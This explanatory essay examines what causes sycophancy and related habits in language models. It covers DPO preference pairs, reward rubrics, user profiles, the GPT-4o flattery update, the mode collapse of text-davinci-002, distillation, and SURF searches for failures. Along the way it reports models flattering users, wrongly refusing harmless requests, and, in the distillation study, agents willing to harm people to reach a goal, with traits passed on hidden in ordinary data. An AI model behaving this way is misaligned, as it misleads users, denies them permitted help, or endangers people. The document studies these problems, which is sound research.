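The pairs look harmless to a reader. A judge model found that 5.9% of the chosen replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with a stance the user had taken. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen reply 10.6% of the time. An activation method had worked for Goodfire on harmful requests, but using it to remove the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not reduce sycophancy. So preference tuning can make a model sycophantic even if no labeler rewards flattery.

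Changing the optimizer affected sycophancy less than changing the teachers, as long as the new method also learned from both good and bad replies. Six such methods, including KTO and SimPO, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, while SFT on the chosen replies produced less.

These experiments help explain why preference tuning looks so inconsistent across released models. The effect of DPO depends on the source of the preference pairs. Tülu 3's official DPO stage slightly reduced sycophancy here, as it did in the pushback tests of Yao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues. But when Blank and colleagues ran DPO on the same Tülu 3 checkpoint with new pairs written by the two Qwen models, its sycophancy rate more than doubled.

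The size of DPO's effect also depends on the test. For Olmo 3, DPO added 20 points here but only 3.3 in the pushback test that Yang and colleagues used, where the SFT checkpoint already gave in 60.5% of the time. The 0.6% rate isn't necessarily good news, because it counts only correct answers that a model abandons, and a model that rejected every correction would score zero. Testing the reversed-label model on questions it first got wrong would show whether it had learned to be honest or just to resist correction.

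### When agreement is the right answer

If the café owner says that rent will probably be the largest cost, the assistant can agree without being sycophantic. A test that counts every agreement as sycophancy would still mark that reply down. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, tried to count only agreement that the assistant should not have given.

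Their grader first classifies the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, or a personal experience that nobody else can check. It then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A reply counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correction. The grader matched the majority of human labelers on 92% of 299 examples and experts' judgments on 93% of 99 others.

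Bhattacharjee and colleagues used this grader to study three possible sources of sycophancy. For preference data, they compared how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two with how often it was the less agreeable. In HH-RLHF, it was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The table gives this margin for three datasets of human judgments.

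| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues examined, people favored agreement much more for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, which weakens the case against that dataset. Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern, and its largest margin in this table is for invalid moral claims. Even a dataset that rewards agreement only with valid claims could teach sycophancy, because a model may learn the simpler rule that agreeing earns reward.

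The second source was the rubric a language model uses to score replies during training. The researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that made a judge especially likely to favor sycophantic replies. For each value, they wrote one rubric emphasizing it and one emphasizing its opposite, then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on each. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasizing rubrics and 36.9% with their opposites, a gap of 2.95 points before rounding. The emphasizing rubric produced more of it for all 20 values. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions, so the result shows that a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy, but not that most rubrics do.

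The third source was a description of the user in the prompt. Adding a one-paragraph profile that matched the imagined user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 finished models, with their weights held fixed. Every model's rate rose, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile had little effect, which suggests that the match mattered more than the extra text. A long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.45 points, and placing it between the profile and the question weakened the profile's effect.

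### Why the three results can't be ranked

The first figure, 10.6, describes labels, and nobody trained a model on them in this study. The same margin could produce a large or small change in behavior, depending on the optimizer and its strength. Comparing 10.6 with 2.95 and 6.97 therefore doesn't show that preference data matter most and rubrics least.

The rubric figure compares two opposite instructions. Compared with a neutral rubric, which gave 37.9%, emphasizing the value added only about 2 points. The gap was still widening when training stopped, from 1.66 points at step 500 to 2.95 at step 1,000, so a longer run might have given a larger figure. The figure also comes from one small model with deliberately chosen values.

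The profile figure is an average over models whose rates without a profile ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, so the same percentage-point rise can mean very different changes in odds. The models had also finished post-training, which may have taught them to use profiles in this way. If so, the share attributed to the prompt would include some of the effect of training.

A fair comparison of the three sources would use the same starting model and the same outcome throughout. A developer could apply DPO with either a high-margin or a low-margin preference dataset, follow it with GRPO under either an emphasizing or a neutral rubric, and test all four resulting models with and without the user's profile. The eight sycophancy rates would show how the sources combine, though only for that model and those settings.

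### What OpenAI could isolate

OpenAI faced the same problem with its GPT-4o update of April 2025. Its first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On May 2, OpenAI gave a fuller account, in which the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and fresher data.

The company's return to the old version is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery. But we can't tell from it which change was responsible, because the company reversed them all at once.

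OpenAI suggested that the changes did their harm in combination, but the published evidence doesn't establish that they interacted. The company had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy, so a single change could have caused most of the flattery and still looked beneficial. Trials with a small number of users couldn't settle the question either, because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal that OpenAI suspected of favoring agreeable replies.

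OpenAI was also unsure how much memory, which gives a model information about the user much as a profile does, contributed to sycophancy. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Asking the updated model the same questions with memory on and off would have measured memory's effect at the time of use without any further training, but not the effect of training the model to use memory differently.

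The company normally tests adjustments separately before combining them, so it may already have had many of the models it needed. Suppose the update contained only the three changes to feedback, memory and data. The old model, the three single-change models and the full update would cover five of the eight possible combinations. Testing those five for sycophancy could show whether any change was sufficient alone. Training and testing the other three, each of which leaves out one change, would show which changes were necessary.

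### The evidence and the missing runs

The table rates the evidence for each cause, not the size of its effect.

| Finding | Factor it implicates | How strongly | Run still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models move toward an answer named in the prompt | Pretraining | Strong for the stage in the models tested, weak for any particular text | Pretrain small models with and without text written by assistants |
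| Post-trained models give way more to a bare objection | Post-training, from SFT onward | Moderate, because other tests found base models that give way | Train one base model on several SFT datasets and use the same pushback test throughout |
| Advice becomes more validating by the end of SFT | Example replies, or learning to act as an assistant | Strong for the timing, weak for the data | Run SFT on the same prompts with candid or validating replies |
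| Reversing the preference labels changes the rate from 35% to 0.6% | Preference data, given DPO | Strong for Olmo 3 7B | Repeat with new seeds and include questions on which the user is right |
| Six contrastive methods match or exceed DPO, and SFT produces a smaller rise | Optimizer, given these pairs | Moderate, because SFT uses only half of each pair | Run PPO with a reward model trained on the same pairs |
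| People often prefer the more agreeable reply | Human preference data | Moderate for the incentive, weak for its effect on a model | Train with and without the pairs that reward inappropriate agreement |
| Rubrics that emphasize supportive values raise agreement | Reward, given GRPO | Moderate for the mechanism, weak for how common it is | Repeat with ordinary rubrics and larger models |
| A matching user profile raises agreement in 14 models | Text in the prompt, given trained weights | Strong for the direction | Give the same profiles to the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of one lineage |
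| GPT-4o flatters users after an update | Some part of the update | Strong for the bundle, weak for any one change | Test each change alone and the full update with each change left out |

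## What comparisons of public models can and cannot show

Most public claims about why a model behaves as it does rest on less evidence than OpenAI had about GPT-4o. Someone compares two released models' answers to the same questions and attributes a difference to a training method that one of the companies uses. A widely read 2022 post did this, attributing a model's habits to RLHF when OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF.

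### The case of text-davinci-002

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by a pseudonymous researcher called Janus, describes tests of text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI offered through its API. Janus asked it odd questions such as "are bugs real?" and got nearly the same reply each time, although the replies were random samples. The model often gave its next token a probability above 99%. When Janus asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while davinci, an OpenAI base model, spread its choices fairly evenly. The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF".

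The explanation was plausible, because optimizing for reward concentrates probability on the highest-scoring replies. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) also encouraged the assumption, since its main text credited RLHF for the InstructGPT models and only a footnote disclosed that the versions in the API used "a similar but slightly different training method". Janus discussed the model's habits with dozens of people for months, and nobody questioned the assumption.

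Several sources then told Janus that the premise was wrong, and Janus corrected the post and shortened its title. OpenAI later published an index of its models. According to the summary of it in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by SFT on human-written answers and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. This is close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning with human judges and involves no reinforcement learning.

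The comparison of text-davinci-002 with davinci was also flawed because the models differed in their pretraining as well as their post-training. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a different base model, code-davinci-002, whose training data included billions of lines of source code.

OpenAI's next model, text-davinci-003, did go through RLHF with PPO, which made a better test possible. Other researchers gave it Janus's prompt for a random number, and its answers did not concentrate on 97. They then tried more prompts on text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the base model, code-davinci-002, and found that the base model's answers were not consistently the most varied.

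These results don't rule out RLHF as a cause of repetitive output, however. The researchers measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the possible values of a single number, and a model can vary its words while telling the same story every time. One user who wrote poetry with both models found text-davinci-003 much more repetitive. That model may also have had different training data, so the optimizer was not necessarily the only change.

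According to Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If one of those models had gone through RLHF and already favored stock answers, SFT would have reproduced the habit, and RLHF would be an indirect cause. The test on text-davinci-003 can't rule this out, because that model came later and did not write the samples. To find out, someone would have to put Janus's questions to the models that wrote them.

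Outsiders can no longer repeat even the original comparison. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on January 4, 2024, and automatically switched programs that asked for davinci to a newer model. An old script would fail when it requested either text-davinci model, and would test the newer model instead of davinci without warning.

### What differs between two released assistants

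Suppose a reviewer shows the café plan to two companies' assistants, and one of them flatters the owner more. Any of these differences could be responsible:

| What may differ | How it could produce the extra flattery |
|---|---|
| Base model | The pretraining text contained more replies written by agreeable assistants |
| Training data | The example replies or preferences favored praise |
| Teacher models | The example replies came from another company's flattering model |
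| Optimizer | One method amplified a small preference for praise more than another |
| Optimization strength | One company trained for longer or penalized movement less |
| Hidden prompt | One product's system prompt asks for warmth |
| Template and settings | The reviewer used the wrong markers or turned on written reasoning for only one model |
| Silent updates | One company changed its model between the two tests |

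The reviewer can remove some of these differences by querying both APIs on the same day, with no system prompt and the same settings. The rest depend on choices that companies rarely disclose. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a public report on the model's testing), Anthropic describes post-training as "a variety of techniques", including reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, and lists the kinds of training data but not their proportions.

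A single model's behavior can change with its settings. On Anthropic's test, Opus 4.5 refused 0.18% of harmless requests in its default mode and 0.27% when it reasoned at length first. Anthropic's other recent models refused less often when they reasoned at length, so turning reasoning on could change how the models compare.

*Improving Language Models via Plug-and-Play Retrieval Feedback* (2023) used text-davinci-003 rather than ChatGPT or GPT-4 because OpenAI had announced continuing changes to the weights of those two models. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024.

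### A 99-point gap with no known cause

Murray and colleagues built SURF, which finds odd replies from a model, and TURF, which traces them to training data. SURF doesn't need access to the model's weights, so they could run it on commercial assistants.

A SURF search begins with a written description of a failure, such as refusing a harmless request. SURF combines up to five prompt features, for example "the query is in Russian", and has a language model write a prompt that has them all. It sends about 360 such prompts to the assistant in each round. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. SURF keeps the highest-scoring cases and makes their features more likely to appear in the next round. The researchers usually ran 15 such searches in parallel. For each model, the table gives the percentage of the final 75 outputs that really showed the failure.

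| Model | Needless code | Analysis that ignores the user's needs | Wrongly correcting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 12 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 91 | 39 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 39 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 63 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 13 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4 | 60 | 13 | 100 |
| Tülu 3 | 47 | 100 | 85 | 97 |

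The 100% for Haiku means that the search could fill its whole list with wrongful refusals, not that Haiku refuses every harmless request. Most of the failures in the table were repeatable. When the researchers reworded the prompts they had found and sampled 100 replies to each version, the models still failed tens of percent of the time on average, except in the search for needless mathematics, which found little.

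SURF searched separately for each model, so Haiku, Sonnet and Opus did not get the same questions. The 1% for Opus could mean that Opus rarely refuses wrongly, or that the search missed many of its wrongful refusals. The prompt features came from Tülu 3's training data, which may cover some models' weaknesses better than others'. Murray and colleagues also used Opus 4.5 to help judge replies, and a model may judge refusals like its own too leniently.

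Anthropic tested the same three models on one fixed set of harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Opus refused 0.23% of them, Haiku 0.10% and Sonnet 0.05%. Opus had by far the fewest refusals under SURF but the most here, though all three rates are very low. Both results can be right, because the fixed set measures how often a model refuses across many requests, while SURF measures how easily a search can find requests the model refuses. Giving each model all 225 prompts found for the three models would make the SURF comparison fairer.

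That would show how large the difference is on shared questions, but not what caused it. The system card doesn't describe how the three models' data, teachers or optimization strength differ, so the gap can't support a claim about the effect of any of these factors.

A shared mistake doesn't identify a cause either. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Haiku replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never rejected "Isn't 2+5=7?" Sonnet also rejected many correct sums. A mistake this specific probably has a common source, but that could be a batch of examples that taught both models to reject false claims, as Tülu 3's data did, or one model might have learned the mistake from the other's replies.

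The searches in the table used no system prompt. When Murray and colleagues added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its chat products, they found far fewer repeatable failures. Comparing Haiku through the API with Opus in the chat product would therefore change the prompt as well as the model.

### Which designs support which claims

Common ways of comparing models differ in how many explanations they rule out. The table lists them from weakest to strongest evidence about causes.

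| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Models from different companies | The questions and some settings | The two models behave differently |
| Models from one company | Probably some data and methods, usually undisclosed | Something that differs between the models matters |
| Two recipes on one base model, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3 | Pretraining | Something in post-training matters |
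| Adjacent checkpoints in one lineage | All training before the stage | The stage changed the behavior |
| Retraining with one change | Everything except the change and random noise | The change caused the difference in this setup, if it exceeds the noise |

Comparing Llama 3.1 Instruct with Tülu 3 is useful because Meta and Ai2 started from the same base models. If Tülu 3 shows a behavior that Llama 3.1 Instruct lacks, pretraining alone can't explain it. The cause could be any combination of the data, teacher models, optimizer, tuning strength and chat template.

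Tülu 3 also allows roughly the reverse comparison, because Ai2 used the same SFT data for base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Murray and colleagues measured three habits from the SFT data at each size. The 8B model showed them most consistently, but they were also clear in the two larger models.

Comparing adjacent checkpoints can narrow the cause of a behavior to one training stage, but as with Olmo 3, only retraining can separate the effects of that stage's optimizer, data and starting point.

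A retraining experiment on one small model establishes a cause in that model, but a survey of six companies' assistants is better evidence of how widespread a behavior is and what a seventh company's assistant might do. Murray and colleagues did both. They used SURF to find wrongful corrections in every model they tested, and they showed by retraining that particular examples caused some of these corrections in Tülu 3. A similar cause is therefore plausible in the commercial models, but nobody outside those companies can retrain them to check.

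Comparisons near the top of the table can still refute a claim. For example, text-davinci-002 gave stock answers without having gone through RLHF itself, so a model does not need its own RLHF training to behave that way. A single base model that flatters users would disprove the claim that flattery requires post-training.

### Forty models can amount to seven

Testing many models does not by itself solve these problems. Suppose a researcher collects 40 open models and finds that the ones trained with DPO flatter users more. If most of the DPO models descend from Llama and most of the others from Qwen, the base model could explain the whole pattern. Adding another 40 models with the same imbalance wouldn't rule that out.

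Even with a balanced collection, 40 models are not 40 independent observations. Models that share a base inherit the same pretraining, including its accidents. Survey statisticians use a simple formula for this problem. With n models in groups of m, and a correlation ρ between the results of models in the same group, the effective number of observations is

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

If 40 models are built on four bases, ten on each, and the correlation between models sharing a base is 0.5, the effective sample size is 40/5.5, or about seven. Treating the models as independent would understate the uncertainty by more than half.

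*Spanner* (2026), which compares models' weights to measure how closely they are related, handles shared lineage well. Its test set includes 83 pairs in which a developer trained one model from the other's weights, but the models come from only 34 lineages. To estimate uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly drew whole lineages at random, with repeats, and recalculated the result each time. If a finding depends on one lineage, the result changes a lot when that lineage is left out.

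The same caution applies to sycophancy, where Yao and colleagues made 200 comparisons between base models and their descendants, but from only five lineages. Comparing each base model with its own descendant was still the right choice, because it holds pretraining fixed. A survey of DPO can do the same by comparing models with and without DPO on each base, then counting bases instead of models.

Interpreting a comparison of public models requires knowing which models are related. Companies don't release the weights of most commercial models, so outsiders have to infer their ancestry from replies. PhyloLM, a method adapted from genetics, treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of the reply as a variant of that gene. It considers two models close relatives if they produce similar mixes of variants. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across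 Language Models* (2026) ran PhyloLM on 30 models alongside its own measure of similarity, which uses ordinary chat replies. The two methods ranked pairs of models differently, so a family tree inferred from replies is uncertain.

### Traits that cross between families

Distillation, or training one model on another's replies, can give two models the same trait even if their base models differ. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested how well distillation transfers behavior from one company's model to another's.

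The researchers made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to harm people to reach a goal and the other more careful to avoid it. Both versions answered the same science and mathematics questions. The researchers kept only the correct answers, which contained no harmful requests or refusals. They then used SFT to train smaller models on each set of answers, and tested these models as business agents that had to choose between their goal and avoiding harm. The table shows how often the smaller models avoided harm.

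| Student | Careful teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 points |
| IBM's Granite 4.1 8B | 51.5% | 28.0% | 23.5 points |

The two teachers differed by 31.4 points on the same test, so a large part of that gap passed to a student from another company through correct answers to ordinary questions. A reader could hardly have found the cause in the data, because much of the effect in Granite came from about 2% of the tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather", at points where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. Training without those tokens reduced Granite's gap to 9.5 points, while leaving out an equal number of random tokens did not reduce it.

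The effect was weaker with Mistral teachers, and there was little difference with Granite. Even the Qwen teachers had no consistent effect on how often students refused harmful requests. The researchers also deliberately trained the teachers in opposite directions, so the result doesn't show how much ordinary distillation shapes released models.

A student model may pick up more of its teacher's traits from a larger dataset. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave teacher models a preference for one of 16 animals and had them write data on unrelated subjects, such as lists of numbers. The student's strongest new preference matched the teacher's animal for two of the 16 animals with 1,000 examples, and for 14 with 40,000. A developer who tested a small sample of the data could therefore miss a trait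 that appears after full training. Traits also passed between different model families, though less cleanly.

Distillation can make related models look independent. Assistants built on Llama, Qwen and Granite might all flatter users because their developers trained them on replies from the same commercial assistant, rather than because language modeling in general produces flattery. The Granite result also shows why a habit in one company's model isn't reliable evidence about that company's own preferences.

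Similar behavior in two models can suggest that one was distilled from the other, but doesn't prove it. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work, used the same full set of actions as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) found that models from the same provider were 5.9 points more alike in how they used tools than models from different providers. It treats an unusually close match between models from different providers as a sign of distillation. Such a match could also arise because both models learned from the same public examples, or because a task has one efficient solution.

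### Common claims and what they need

The table lists common causal claims, the minimum evidence needed to support each one, and wording that public evidence might justify. Its percentages are invented.

| Claim | Least evidence needed | Wording that public evidence could justify |
|---|---|---|
| "RLHF causes X" | Copies of one checkpoint trained with RLHF and another named method, using the same prompts and preferences, several strengths and several seeds | "X is more common in this model than in its base model, and the developer used RLHF among other methods" |
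| "This lab's data cause X" | Retraining with the suspected examples changed, and again with as many random examples changed | "X is more common in this lab's models than in the others tested" |
| "The system prompt causes X" | The same model version and questions with the prompt, without it, and with a neutral prompt of equal length | "Adding this prompt raised X from 20% to 60% in this version" |
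| "This model learned X from another company's model" | Copies of one student trained on replies from teachers with and without X | "Both models show X, and the developer trained one on the other's replies" |
| "The latest update causes X" | Both versions tested with the same prompt and settings | "X became more common in the product between these two dates" |
| "Language models in general do X" | Models with unrelated bases and teachers | "X appeared in models from five of the six base families tested" |

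Janus could safely have written that text-davinci-002 gave much less varied answers than davinci. That claim includes no cause, so the correction would not have affected it.

Claims about the effect of a system prompt are the easiest for outsiders to test, provided the company publishes the prompt and lets people use the same model without it. Developers can test such claims more thoroughly. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compares its chat product with the API without a system prompt, and reports that safety instructions in the prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. This comparison can show the effect of the whole prompt, but to credit the safety instructions, Anthropic would also need a run with only those instructions removed.

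### What developers could disclose

The most useful disclosure, and one of the simplest, would be a list of the training methods used for each model, under the exact name that customers use. OpenAI said in its footnote that the API models were trained differently from the published method, but not how. The list should also name each model's base model and any teacher models, so that researchers can tell which models are related.

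Companies could publish how often a behavior appears after each training stage without releasing any weights or data. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used "helpful-only" versions, which had no harmlessness training, to test for dangerous abilities, but it ran its refusal tests only on the final model. Running the harmless requests from those refusal tests on a helpful-only version would show roughly how much harmlessness training increases wrongful refusals. The result would still combine the effects of data and methods, but it would be much more informative than comparing Opus with Haiku.

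Developers also run many experiments that change one thing at a time, and they could publish the behavioral results, including those for changes that had no effect. Reporting how much repeated runs differ would help readers judge whether a gap between two releases is larger than noise. A table of refusal or flattery rates reveals little about a company's data and recipes, which it may have good commercial reasons to keep secret.

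Outside researchers need to know exactly which model and prompt they are testing. Companies can give every version a dated name, publish its system prompt and chat template, and announce changes to the weights. Before withdrawing a model, they could run a public set of questions on it and release the replies. They should include many replies per question, because a single reply to "are bugs real?" wouldn't have shown that text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer every time.
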